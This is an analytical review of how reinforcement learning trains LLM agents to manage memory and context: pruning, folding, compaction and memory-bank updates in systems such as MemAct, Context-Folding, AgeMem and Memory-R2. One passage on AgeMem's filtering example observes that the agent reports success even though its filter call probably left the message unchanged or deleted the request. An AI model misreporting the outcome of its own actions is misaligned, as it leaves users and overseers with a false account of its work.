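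The individual numbers are not very reliable. Each of these test datasets has only one text and 100 questions, so the improvement on TREC-Coarse could be chance. Some changes are also the opposite of what one would expect. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the agent stores an average of 118,000 tokens from novels, compared with 19,000 at the lower weight. Its score on Banking77 recovers to 0.38 when the weight rises to 0.4. Differences between training runs may explain part of this.

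The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Mem-α's size term penalizes every token. In ABBEL, Lidayan and colleagues penalize only tokens above a set threshold, to stop the agent from compressing its notes so far that it fails the task. An agent trained this way can keep a modest set of examples without penalty.

### One conversation about condos

In their published example, Wang and colleagues give three models the same chunk, a conversation from 8 March 2023. A user looking for a flat asks an assistant how to minimise noise in a condo, and the assistant gives advice.

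| Store | Untrained Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1-mini | Mem-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Empty | User wants less noise and is looking for condos downtown | User wants advice on condo living and is looking downtown |
| Semantic | One general entry about the user seeking advice | Three entries: noise, neighbourhoods, research | Two entries: noise tips, research methods |
| Episodic | One entry with the user's question and the assistant's reply | Three entries with the same time, all about the user | One entry with the user's question and the assistant's reply |

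Training improved the core and semantic stores. The trained model keeps the advice itself, while the untrained model's only semantic entry records just that the user wanted advice. The untrained model would probably fail to answer a later question about soundproofing.

Wang and colleagues also praise the trained agent for combining events that happened at the same time and for including the assistant's side of the conversation. But the untrained model, whose episodic entry they mark "Concise and Complete", already did both. These habits therefore fail the fourth test for an unspecified strategy. They distinguish Mem-α from GPT-4.1-mini, a different model, but don't show what training added.

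### Who decided where things go?

The division among stores was mostly specified in advance. The prompt assigns core memory to an understanding of the user, a summary of a book or a set of classification rules. It assigns episodic memory to timestamped actions, including the assistant's, and semantic memory to key facts. The content term rewards the agent for following this scheme. Qwen3-32B checks entries against separate criteria for each store, such as whether an episodic entry has a clear time.

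The content term, however, doesn't reward the agent for using all three stores. It measures the share of writes that are valid, so an agent that wrote only valid semantic facts would get the full score. Almost anything written to core memory counts as valid, except a placeholder such as "Here we save the summary" with no summary after it. If training reliably taught the agent to fill core memory, that came from the prompt and the answer reward.

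Removing the content term lowers the average validation score from 0.62 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues call this "catastrophic performance degradation". That is too strong for the validation results, because about two-thirds of the improvement over the untrained model remains. The drop is larger on the test texts, from 0.59 to 0.44.

This ablation doesn't show whether the agent would learn to sort information without being rewarded for it, because Wang and colleagues report only the total size of the memory, not how much went into each store. They attribute the lower scores to disorganised memory, but without the content term the total also falls by a third on the test texts, so the agent may have lost accuracy by storing less. The totals also don't show whether the trained agent neglected semantic or episodic memory. Core memory is limited to 512 tokens, so it can make up at most 7% of the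 average validation memory.

CMI-Mem, a later system from July 2026, does have counts for each store. It trains another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and adds a procedural store for recipes, routines and other step-by-step instructions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compare a version rewarded for correct answers with one that also earns a reward for new information. The extra reward is high when a note reflects parts of the current conversation that existing notes don't cover. Each cell gives entries and characters:

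| Store | Answers only | Answers and new information |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 3.9 / 3.4K | 2.7 / 3.5K |
| Episodic | 284.1 / 207.2K | 318.8 / 227.9K |
| Semantic | 242.6 / 105.3K | 231.5 / 104.4K |
| Procedural | 139.9 / 138.2K | 82.6 / 84.4K |

According to the prompt for the procedural store, most conversations contain nothing procedural, and in those cases the model should write nothing. When the model is trained with the answer reward alone, the store still takes up 30% of all characters in memory. Adding a reward for new information reduces that to 20%. The procedural entries may have repeated advice already stored elsewhere, which would earn little of the added reward.

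The model seems to overuse the procedural store, but the prompt's advice may be wrong for these conversations. It was trained on LongMemEval, where users often ask an assistant how to do things, and a list of soundproofing tips could reasonably count as a procedure. There are also no counts for the untrained model, which may have used the procedural store just as much.

The balance between stores could also depend on how training weights each one. *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scales the training updates for each kind of memory by its contribution to later answers. CMI-Mem similarly multiplies the reward by four for the store whose entries the answering system retrieves most often. A store with more entries has more chances of having one retrieved, so this rule could favour a store that was already large, even if its notes were not the most useful.

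## How agents learned to cut and summarise their own context

In the systems described so far, the harness controls when the memory changes. MEM1 rewrites its notes on every turn, and MemAgent and Mem-α update theirs after every chunk of text. In three systems published between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent calls a tool when it chooses to change its context. Training could therefore also teach the agent when to make changes, so that it discards a search result only after it has finished using it.

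The teams behind these systems also counted certain actions before and after training, which the developers of Memory-R1 and MEM1 did not do.

### Deleting, branching and filtering

*Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent, MemAct, one extra tool for pruning its history. Every call in that history has an ID. To use the tool, the agent writes a note and lists the IDs of the calls it no longer needs. The harness deletes those calls and their results but keeps the note, which the agent can delete later in the same way.

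*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that opens a branch with instructions for a side task, works there with its usual tools, and closes the branch with a message about the outcome. The harness then removes everything in the branch except that message from the agent's context. A folding agent has to recognise in advance that a piece of work belongs in a branch, whereas a MemAct agent can clean up its context afterwards.

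*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgeMem, which has six tools. Four of them add, update, delete and retrieve entries in a memory bank. The other two shrink the context, one by summarising past messages and the other by filtering them. To filter, the agent describes what it wants to remove, and software deletes every message that is similar enough to the description.

MemAct uses Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. AgeMem uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Context-Folding uses Seed-OSS, an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters.

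### Training on a history that changes midway

All three systems face the same problem as MEM1. The full transcript of an attempt contains text the agent could no longer see when it wrote the later parts. MemAct solves this by splitting the transcript into segments wherever the agent edits its context. Suppose an agent makes six searches, prunes five of them, makes four more and answers. The first segment runs from the question to the pruning call. The second starts with the question, the surviving search and the note, and runs to the answer. Training then scores each token given the context the agent had when it wrote that token.

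Zhang and colleagues rebuild the shortened history from scratch because an attention mask like MEM1's would leave traces of the deleted text. The mask can hide that text from later tokens, but the model wrote its note while the text was still in view, so the note's internal representation carries information from it. Sun and colleagues similarly keep the main thread and each branch as separate sequences, and Yu and colleagues record each step with the context the agent had at the time.

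MemAct and AgeMem use advantage broadcasting, which assigns credit crudely. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to treating summaries like any other action. A summary determines what the agent reads from then on, so when training changes how the agent writes summaries, it also changes the inputs the agent has to act on, which can make learning unstable. FoldAct calculates the training loss for summaries separately from the loss for other actions. It also adds a term that encourages the agent to behave as it would with the full history.

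### MemAct deletes most of what it reads

MemAct's reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −0.1 for an attempt that exceeds 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps. There is no bonus for pruning, so the agent has a reason to keep its context under the limit but not to make it as short as possible.

The prompt is worded much more strongly, calling pruning a core reasoning tool and telling the agent to "use it throughout every step". It also specifies headings in each note for the objective, the facts, the current status and any assumptions.

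The agent had also practised pruning before reinforcement learning began. Zhang and colleagues found that even strong models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the pruning tool, used it repeatedly or lost track of the task afterwards. They therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 produce examples with added messages, which suggested pruning once the context reached 8,000 tokens and insisted on it above 16,000. They kept 930 successful examples, deleted the messages, and trained the Qwen models to imitate the edited examples. So the agents first learned when to prune from a schedule based on context length.

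The table shows what reinforcement learning then changed on tasks that combine two to eight questions. Each cell gives the average per task before and after this training, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and questions | Searches and other task calls | Prunings | Prunings per 100 task calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2 questions | 12.0 → 13.6 | 1.6 → 2.1 | 13 → 15 |
| 7B, 4 questions | 18.7 → 20.6 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 13 → 16 |
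| 7B, 8 questions | 21.8 → 25.2 | 2.8 → 3.7 | 13 → 15 |
| 14B, 2 questions | 10.4 → 8.7 | 1.5 → 1.4 | 14 → 16 |
| 14B, 4 questions | 15.3 → 14.6 | 2.2 → 2.1 | 14 → 14 |
| 14B, 8 questions | 22.1 → 20.2 | 3.7 → 3.9 | 17 → 19 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each model learned a strategy suited to its capacity, with the smaller one pruning more often to cope with its limits. The smaller model's raw count does rise much more, but it also searches more after training, which gives it more to prune. Relative to the number of task calls, both models prune about 15% more often on eight-question tasks, and the larger model prunes more often than the smaller one. The models differ more clearly in how training changed the amount of work they do, which increased for the smaller model and decreased for the larger one.

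The agents also delete most of the records of their calls. With eight questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model makes about 29 calls of all kinds and removes the records of about 26 from its context, at 7.0 records per pruning. The 14-billion-parameter model removes about 20 of 24. Both models already removed more than 80% of their records before reinforcement learning. They seem to clear the accumulated records every six or seven calls and leave a note of about 200 tokens, rather than pick out irrelevant results.

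One possible exception is that, after reinforcement learning, the larger model's deletions cluster around two sizes, about two records and about six. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small deletions as removing distractions during research and the large ones as clearing up after finishing a question. Neither the prompt nor the reward distinguishes the two, so this is a reasonable candidate for a strategy that the model learned without it being specified. However, the average deletion contains more than five records, so the small ones are probably a minority, and there is no count of how many large ones follow a finished question.

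Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over tasks with two to eight questions, from 0.434 to 0.485 for the smaller model and from 0.553 to 0.591 for the larger. Both models had trained on tasks with at most three questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a bigger improvement, from 0.485 to 0.591, but that compares the trained small model with the trained large one.

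They also trained a version of Search-R1 on the same data, without the pruning tool. At 14 billion parameters, it scores 0.625 with two questions and 0.393 with eight, compared with MemAct's 0.660 and 0.543. The two do equally well on single questions. These results favour deletion more than the comparison by Lidayan and colleagues, in which a full-history agent did about as well as ABBEL. However, if the Search-R1 agent also had to stay under 20,000 tokens, it may have failed some long tasks because it reached that limit.

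The larger MemAct model uses 57% fewer tokens than its Search-R1 counterpart. The smaller one uses exactly as many as its counterpart because it makes more calls, which use up the tokens it saves.

### A good note and a bad guess

In one published example, the agent has three questions to answer. For the first, it has found a candidate, the British shop chain Bargain Booze, but hasn't confirmed that the company was founded in 1981. It deletes the records of nine earlier calls and writes a note that names the candidate, marks the founding date as unconfirmed, and lists checking it as the next step before the other two questions.

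In an odder example, the agent has worked out what the reggae band Groundation has in common with Jamaica. It ends its note by writing that it is ready to give the final answer, but deletes ten records before answering. This saves almost nothing, because only the answer is left to write. Zhang and colleagues classify the deletion as preparation for the answer, but it could just be a habit encouraged by the prompt's instruction to prune constantly.

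Pruning goes wrong when the agent has to find the nationality of the author of *The Thing of It Is*. Its searches turn up two works with similar titles, one by the novelist William Goldman and one by the journalist John Callaway. The agent assumes the question is about Callaway's work, deletes six records, and notes that assumption as its conclusion.

In a second failure, the agent can't find an actress born in 1956 who recorded the song "Something There", so it writes in its note that the answer must be Toni Braxton. It has no evidence that she recorded the song.

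In neither case does the agent quite lose information it needs. In the first, the note still mentions both authors, so the agent could have searched again. The deletion removes the untidy evidence around the guess, leaving the guess as the most definite thing in the context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may also delete something that becomes relevant only later, as MemAgent did with Bill Murray's brother, but they don't give an example of it doing so.

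### What Context-Folding's penalties changed

Context-Folding's reward is much more specific about context use. Sun and colleagues found that an outcome reward alone didn't teach the agent to fold well. It did bulky work in the main thread until it ran out of room, or stayed in a branch after finishing the side task. Their algorithm, FoldGRPO, therefore adds a penalty $Q_{i,t}$ for individual tokens to the outcome reward $R_i$, which is 1 or 0:

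$$s_{i,t} = \min(1, \max(0, R_i + Q_{i,t})), \qquad A_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the token's score, which lies between 0 and 1, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards. The penalty is −1 for tokens in the main thread once that thread fills more than half of the 32,768-token limit, except in turns that open a branch. It is −0.2 for tokens in a branch that strays from its instructions and −1 for a failed tool call. GPT-5-nano judges whether a branch has strayed.

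Suppose half the attempts in a group succeed. Tokens in a successful attempt normally have an advantage of +1. If the main thread grows too long, its tokens get −1, as if the attempt had failed, except for the turns that open branches, which keep their +1. Tokens in a branch that strays from its task get +0.6. Failed attempts already score 0, and no score can fall below 0, so the penalties don't affect them. FoldGRPO therefore favours successful attempts that keep the main thread short enough and the branches on task, but it doesn't distinguish between failed attempts.

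Sun and colleagues also trained a second agent with the same tools but ordinary GRPO, so comparing the two agents isolates the effect of the penalties. They tested both on BrowseComp-Plus, which has difficult research questions and a fixed collection of documents, and on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. "Finished" is the share of tasks the agent completed within its context limit.

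| Benchmark and training | Score | Finished | Main-thread tokens | Branches | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, none | 0.420 | 81% | 12,195 | 3.51 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | 0.567 | 74% | 22,285 | 3.88 | 16.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, FoldGRPO | 0.620 | 94% | 7,752 | 4.98 | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench, none | 0.492 | 78% | 47,475 | 3.05 | 72.8 |
| SWE-bench, GRPO | 0.564 | 61% | 48,908 | 3.80 | 79.5 |
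| SWE-bench, FoldGRPO | 0.580 | 96% | 8,885 | 5.90 | 96.5 |

(Two of the SWE-bench lengths exceed the 32,768-token limit, so they probably count something other than the text in view at one time.)

Ordinary GRPO made the agent better at its tasks but worse at managing its context. On the research questions, its main thread nearly doubled in length, although the agent opened slightly more branches. FoldGRPO instead shortened the main thread to well below the length at which the penalty starts. It also raised the share of branches that stayed on topic, from 47% to 75% on coding tasks. The reward directly encouraged these behaviours, so they can't count as strategies the agent found for itself.

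The penalties changed the agent's habits far more than its scores. FoldGRPO scores 5.3 points higher than ordinary GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus (eight of 150 questions) and 1.6 points higher on SWE-bench (eight of 500 tasks). Differences this small could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues report a 7.7% improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, which doesn't match their table. The FoldGRPO agent finishes about 175 more coding tasks than the GRPO agent but solves only eight more, so running out of context was evidently not the main reason the GRPO agent failed.

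The system prompt also affects the score. With its full history in view, the untrained model scored 0.478 on BrowseComp-Plus with the team's own system prompt and about 0.08 with the benchmark's default. This gap of about 40 points is about twice the 20 points that FoldGRPO added to the folding agent's score.

Folding works as intended in the published research example. The agent has to identify a publication that meets several conditions. It explores the topic in its first branch and returns with a candidate. Further searches support some of the conditions but don't confirm them all, so the agent widens the search and finds the correct publication. It uses 107,000 tokens across four branches, but its main thread holds only about 6,000 at the end. The work on the failed candidate takes up a short message there instead of tens of thousands of tokens. Sun and colleagues publish no example of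 a fold that lost something important.

The agent also coped with much longer tasks than it had trained on. It had trained with no more than ten branches, but opened 32.6 on average when Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one request. It evidently didn't give each question its own branch. Neither the penalties nor the tools dictate how it should group questions, so it would be worth knowing how it did.

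### AgeMem was paid to update

Each training attempt in AgeMem has three stages. First, the agent encounters facts in conversation and can store them in its memory bank. The harness then clears the context but keeps the bank, and sends the agent messages on unrelated subjects. Finally, the agent gets a question from HotpotQA and has to retrieve what it stored. Yu and colleagues write that the agent doesn't know the question during the first stage, though their pseudocode lists the question among the inputs.

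The reward has three equal parts, one for the answer, one for managing the context and one for managing the bank. Each of the last two is an average of three terms, so each term is worth a ninth of a point. One bank term gives full marks if the agent updates or deletes any entry, and one context term gives full marks if the agent summarises or filters its context before reaching the limit. An attempt with one update, useful or not, and one early summary therefore earns 2/9 of a point from these two terms, which is two-thirds of the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. The equal weights are hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' description of the answer as the dominant part of the reward.

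These are the average tool calls per attempt on HotpotQA, before and after training:

| Tool | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.92 → 1.64 | 2.49 → 2.64 |
| Update | 0.00 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.34 |
| Delete | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.22 |
| Retrieve | 2.31 → 1.95 | 4.62 → 4.35 |
| Summarise | 1.08 → 0.82 | 0.11 → 0.96 |
| Filter | 0.02 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| All tools | 4.33 → 4.92 | 7.50 → 8.67 |

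The 7-billion-parameter model never updated or deleted an entry before training and sometimes did afterwards, but training directly rewarded those actions. The models' use of the context tools suggests the same explanation. The two models started with 1.10 and 0.26 summaries and filters per attempt and both ended with just over 1.1, close to the one per attempt that the reward gives credit for. They had little other reason to shrink their context, since their prompts averaged about 2,100 tokens and the limit was 8,192.

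Yu and colleagues tested this more directly by training both models with the answer reward alone. Total tool calls fell below the untrained level, from 4.33 to 3.93 for the larger model and from 7.50 to 7.21 for the smaller, so the extra terms caused the overall rise in tool use. Together with ordinary GRPO's effect on Context-Folding and the growth of Mem-α's notes, this suggests that agents rewarded mainly for correct answers don't learn by themselves to keep their context and notes short and organised. Yu and colleagues don't break the answer-only totals down by tool, so the agents might still make some updates without the bonus.

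The extra reward terms slightly improved the larger model's answers, which an LLM judge scored at 0.544, up from 0.509. They barely changed the smaller model's score, which rose from 0.546 to 0.555. Memory quality rose more, from 0.415 to 0.605 for the smaller model. But an LLM measures memory quality by comparing stored entries with the facts needed for the answer, and the reward already encouraged storing entries that an LLM considered useful for the answer.

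Training AgeMem's 4-billion-parameter model adds only 1 point on HotpotQA but, surprisingly, between 7.6 and 15.1 points on four benchmarks it never trained on, which involve household tasks, science experiments, planning and navigation. Better memory management might explain these gains, or the model might have become better at calling tools correctly in general. The tool counts cover only HotpotQA, so we can't tell which.

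Yu and colleagues' example of learned filtering shows a problem with the filter tool. A user asks for a three-day course on machine learning for face recognition, and in the same message mentions an interest in quantum computing, blockchain, robotics, sourdough and latte art. The trained agent calls the tool to filter out these other subjects, then continues with the course. But the tool, as they define it, deletes whole messages, so it would either leave this message unchanged or delete the course request too. The agent reports success in its next line either way. Some of the tool calls in the paper's examples also use argument names that are missing from the tool definitions, so they may be illustrations rather than exact logs.

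### Does choosing the moment help?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether learned timing is useful by making a version of MemAct that prunes every five turns. This version scores 0.582 on average, compared with 0.591 when the agent chooses when to prune, and uses about 15% fewer tokens. It scores slightly higher on two-question tasks and 2.7 points lower on eight-question ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fixed schedule often deletes critical information. That might explain the gap on the longer tasks, but the gap is small enough to be mostly noise. Similar performance would also make sense because the agent prunes every five to seven task calls anyway when it chooses the timing.

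Sun and colleagues trained an agent whose harness summarises the context whenever it is full. When both agents are trained with ordinary GRPO, the folding agent scores 4.0 points higher than the summarising agent on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.4 points higher on SWE-bench. AgeMem with its context tools scores 2.4 points higher on HotpotQA and 3.1 points higher on a science benchmark than a version that retrieves entries automatically at every step.

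The agent that chooses its own timing does better on average in all these comparisons, which is mild evidence that choosing helps. But none of the gaps is large, and the last two comparisons change more than the timing. For example, a folding agent also decides how to divide up its task, and that alone could raise its score by a few points.

### Compaction in deployed coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents call this kind of summarising "compaction". In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI introduced its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", which it said could work coherently over millions of tokens. That wording doesn't specify the reward, what triggers compaction, or how much the training helped. Vaughan's second-hand account, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2026), describes the model as summarising variable names, design decisions, outstanding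 bugs and pending steps when it approaches its context limit. If so, context length determines when the model summarises, and training affects only what the summary contains.

Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that the model's score of 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI's system card also lists evaluations by the outside organisations METR and Apollo Research. But even an independent score for the whole model can't show what training on compaction added unless somebody also tests a version trained without it.

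Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described its method in more detail in *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush). Its coding model, Composer, works until its context reaches a fixed length. The harness then inserts a request for a summary, and Composer can think before writing it. Composer continues from the summary and a record of its plan and remaining tasks. Training again uses advantage broadcasting, so the final reward also applies to the summaries, and Composer learns what to put in them. It doesn't learn when to write one, because the harness decides that.

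The company compared this with an untrained summariser whose prompt runs to thousands of tokens and lists nearly a dozen kinds of content to preserve. Its summaries average more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt is little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush report that Composer's summaries also halve the error caused by compaction, presumably meaning the drop in score compared with an agent that keeps everything. Outsiders can't repeat the test because it used CursorBench, an internal benchmark.

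Composer could have learned to write short summaries without anyone specifying it, since the prompt doesn't seem to ask for brevity and Cassano and Rush mention no reward for it. But the comparison changes the prompt as well as the training, and a model told to fill in a dozen sections will write more than one told to summarise. Giving Composer's short prompt to the model from before this training would show whether it already wrote 1,000-token summaries.

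Cassano and Rush print one complete summary. An early version of Composer was trying to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor, a public test problem that several strong models had failed. It succeeded after 170 turns, and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way. The summary lists what the agent has built, the errors it has fixed, and the exact address at which the program still crashes. It also records that the agent rewrote parts of the user's simulator, which anyone continuing the work would need to know. The summary is good, but it comes from a single success chosen by the company, so we can't tell from it how often Composer's summaries are this good.

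The results easiest to check come from open models. *CompactionRL* (July 2026) reports gains from reinforcement learning with compaction for two GLM models. The larger one, with 106 billion parameters, gained 7.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, reaching 66.8%, and 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, reaching 24.5%. The smaller one, with 30 billion, gained 5.5 and 6.8 points on the same benchmarks. Both models are larger than most in research on trained memory, and the method was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

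Some of these gains may come from better coding rather than better summaries, since the same training can improve both. GLM-5.2 is open, so other researchers could separate the two effects by having a model without this training write its summaries and measuring how far its scores fall.

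## What changed when Memory-R2 spread credit across sessions

When a coding agent leaves a pending bug out of its summary, the omission usually hurts its performance within the same task. A chat assistant may not need a fact until dozens of sessions later, after it has made hundreds of other memory edits. Memory-R1 avoided this delay by training its manager on one edit at a time. *Memory-R2* (May 2026), from some of the same researchers, trains on conversations of up to 32 sessions, in which the agent's earlier edits affect the memory it uses later.

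The memory is still a bank of short sentences. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acts as both extractor and manager, with a different prompt for each role. The extractor picks facts out of a stretch of conversation, and the manager inserts, updates or deletes entries. Unlike Memory-R1, Memory-R2 also trains the extractor, which can therefore learn which remarks to pass to the manager. A fixed model, gpt-oss-120b, answers the questions during training.

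### The same note in two banks

GRPO compares attempts as if they had all faced the same situation, but two attempts face different situations once their memory banks differ. In an invented example, Lena mentions in session 1 that her sister Ruth lives in Oslo, and in session 2 that she will visit her sister Ruth in June. The question is when Lena will visit her sister.

| Attempt | Entry from session 1 | Entry from session 2 | Answer | Advantage |
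|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lena's sister Ruth lives in Oslo | Lena will visit Ruth in June | June | +1 |
| B | Lena has a sister | Lena will visit Ruth in June | Unknown | −1 |

Both attempts write the same entry in session 2. The answering model can connect Ruth with the sister only in attempt A, so training on A makes that entry more likely and training on B makes it less likely. The manager learns almost nothing about how to write the entry. After 20 sessions, the memory banks will differ much more, and an edit's advantage may depend mostly on earlier edits in the same attempt.

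### Rerunning a single session

The *Memory-R2* team's algorithm, LoGo-GRPO, adds comparisons that start from the same bank:

1. The model works through the whole conversation 16 times, and the software saves the bank after each session.
2. The answering model takes questions from each final bank. The edits made in a session earn a reward for the questions whose evidence comes from that session.
3. The algorithm selects each session with a probability of one half. For a selected session, it restores the bank that one of the 16 attempts had just before it and runs that session four more times.
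4. It scores the four resulting banks immediately, on that session's questions, and compares them only with each other.

The two rewards for session $t$ differ in which bank the answering model reads:

$$r_t^{\text{global}} = R(\mathcal{M}_T, Q_t), \qquad r_t^{\text{local}} = R(\mathcal{M}_t, Q_t)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of questions about session $t$. $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the bank right after session $t$, and $\mathcal{M}_T$ is the bank at the end of the conversation. $R$ is the average F1 score of the answers, minus a penalty if the bank exceeds a set fraction of the conversation's length.

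Suppose the algorithm restores attempt B's bank and reruns session 2 four times. In two reruns, the manager writes "Lena will visit her sister Ruth in June", and in the other two it leaves out "her sister". The fuller entries get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training now clearly favors entries that make sense on their own. If the algorithm had restored attempt A's bank, all four reruns would have succeeded and the manager would have learned nothing from them.

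These fairer comparisons are a small part of the training. For a conversation of 32 sessions, the 16 full attempts cover 512 sessions and the reruns add about 64, or about one ninth of the total. For the full attempts, training still compares sessions that have different memory banks.

### A deletion that costs nothing

LoGo-GRPO can penalize the wrong session's edits when the manager deletes information it should have kept. Suppose that in session 5 the manager deletes the entry about Ruth living in Oslo, and the agent later fails a question about where she lives. The evidence for that question comes from session 1, so the failure lowers the reward for the edits in session 1, even though they were fine. It doesn't lower the reward for the edits in session 5, including the deletion, because that reward comes from questions about session 5.

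The local reruns don't correct this, because they also use only the current session's questions. If the bank is over its size limit, a rerun that deletes old entries scores higher than one that keeps them. Questions that need evidence from several sessions may help protect old entries. Otherwise, the reward encourages the manager to store new facts in a form that survives, but gives it little direct reason to preserve old ones.

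### Instructions against losing facts

The manager's prompt limits each entry to one fact and 20 words. An update must keep every claim already in the entry, and the prompt gives shortening "Paris and Rome" to "Paris" as an example of a forbidden update. The manager may delete an entry only when a new fact proves it false, "not merely outdated". The prompt also warns that the entries retrieved for comparison may be irrelevant, and it sets a fixed order for considering the operations.

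*Memory-R2* says that limiting each entry to one fact, preserving earlier claims and tolerating irrelevant search results "proved important in practice". This is plausible, particularly because the reward does little to protect old facts. But none of the published ablations removes these rules, so the claim rests on the team's experience rather than a measured difference.

Memory-R1 presented its merged entry about two dogs as a sign of learning, but the merge would arguably be a mistake under Memory-R2's rules. Adopting another dog is a separate event, and Memory-R2's prompt calls for a separate entry in such cases.

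The instructions to keep every earlier claim and to keep each entry under 20 words conflict after many updates. When space runs out, the manager is supposed to write only the most essential part. One worked example merges a meeting and its topic into a single entry, although the extractor supplied them as two facts. In the deletion example, the manager removes the claim that Samy visited Paris but doesn't record that he never went. The cheese pizza example in Memory-R1's prompt also left out the correction.

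If a trained Memory-R2 manager preserves old claims when it updates an entry, it is following its designers' instructions, so the habit doesn't count as an unspecified strategy. But written instructions weren't enough on their own. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 30.6 to 49.7. If the untrained model had the same prompt, as seems likely, much of what it learned may have been how to follow several pages of instructions.

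### The manager learned more than the extractor

Memory-R2 trains on two LoCoMo conversations with 328 questions and tests on seven others. The table shows results with gpt-oss-120b answering the questions. The answers depend on certain conversation turns, and "missing evidence" is the share of those turns that no entry in the memory bank cites as a source.

| Version | F1 | Judge score | Missing evidence |
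|---|---|---|---|
| Full Memory-R2 | 49.67 | 87.10 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no local reruns | 46.62 | 82.76 | 10.2% |
| Only the manager trained | 45.34 | 81.20 | 16.1% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 44.31 | 78.89 | 33.0% |
| Longer outputs count for more in training | 43.53 | 77.20 | 8.3% |
| Only the extractor trained | 28.30 | 52.90 | 56.5% |
| 32 sessions from the start | 24.12 | 45.99 | 46.5% |

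The local reruns add about 3 points of F1 and cut the missing evidence by a third. The F1 gain is probably real, since it is several times the standard deviation of 0.6 across three runs. It is also modest, which is consistent with the reruns supplying few of the comparisons.

Training the manager matters far more than training the extractor. It accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in F1 over the untrained model, while training the extractor alone slightly lowers the score. Compared with training both, leaving the manager untrained lowers F1 by 21 points, and leaving the extractor untrained lowers it by about 4. Memory-R2 concludes that extraction is the more brittle role when left untrained, but these results suggest the opposite.

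With only the extractor trained, more than half of the evidence is missing from the memory bank, so the untrained manager must have been ignoring facts or deleting them. Memory-R2 doesn't report how many entries the manager inserted, updated or deleted before or after training, which would help show what it was doing wrong. The trained model can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *Memory-R2 7B* page, so someone else could count these operations.

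The measure of missing evidence can't show whether the manager obeys the rule against silent loss. Each entry lists the turns it came from, so if an update keeps that list but drops an old claim, the evidence still counts as present. The table also gives some reason to distrust the measure, because the version with separate models is missing 33% of the evidence but gets a higher F1 score than a version that is missing 8%.

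Memory-R2 trains in stages of at most 8, 16 and 32 sessions, and the memory bank held 194, 416 and 483 entries at the end of each stage. Most of this growth comes from longer conversations, though the paper calls it healthy accumulation. If every conversation had the maximum number of sessions, the bank held about 24 entries per session in the first stage, 26 in the second and 15 in the third. The manager may have become more selective in the third stage, or some conversations may have had fewer than 32 sessions.

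When Memory-R2 trained the manager on 32 sessions from the start, the memory bank grew and then shrank erratically. F1 on the validation conversation peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.27, while the share of missing evidence rose from under 10% to over 70%. According to Memory-R2, early mistakes spread through later sessions and made the reward too noisy to learn from. Finer credit assignment didn't prevent this, but starting with short conversations did.

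Compared with Memory-R1 on the same base model, Memory-R2 raises F1 from 43.14 to 50.60 and the judge score from 61.51 to 80.99. The judge-score gain is less certain. When Xia, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the released model with Mem0's judge prompt for *UNI-MEM*, it scored 71.26, which would halve the lead. They attribute the drop to the prompt. Both prompts call for generous grading, so a difference of nearly 10 points is surprising and gives another reason to put more weight on F1.

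### DeltaMem is paid to reach a target

An alternative is to score the edits directly, without waiting for a question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeltaMem* that questions never cover every entry and that an unreliable answering model adds further noise to the reward. They had gpt-oss-120b invent 300 people, with 25 conversations each, and write down how each conversation should change the memory. A 4- or 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent reads a conversation, can search the memory bank, and then adds or updates entries, but it cannot delete them.

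All attempts at a conversation start from the same generated bank, so the comparisons are fair. But as with Memory-R1, the agent never has to work with a bank it has damaged.

To calculate the reward, software pairs the agent's new and changed entries with the target entries that have similar meanings. Each pair gets a score $s$, the share of the target's keywords that the agent's entry contains. The main reward is then

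$$P = \frac{\sum s}{n_{\text{agent}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum s}{n_{\text{target}}}, \qquad r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $n_{\text{agent}}$ and $n_{\text{target}}$ count the entries on each side. If the agent writes five entries, the target has four, and three pairs score 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the sum is 2. Precision $P$ is 0.4, recall $R$ is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.44. Writing too much lowers precision and leaving things out lowers recall. An update to an entry that should have stayed the same earns nothing, even if its text resembles a target.

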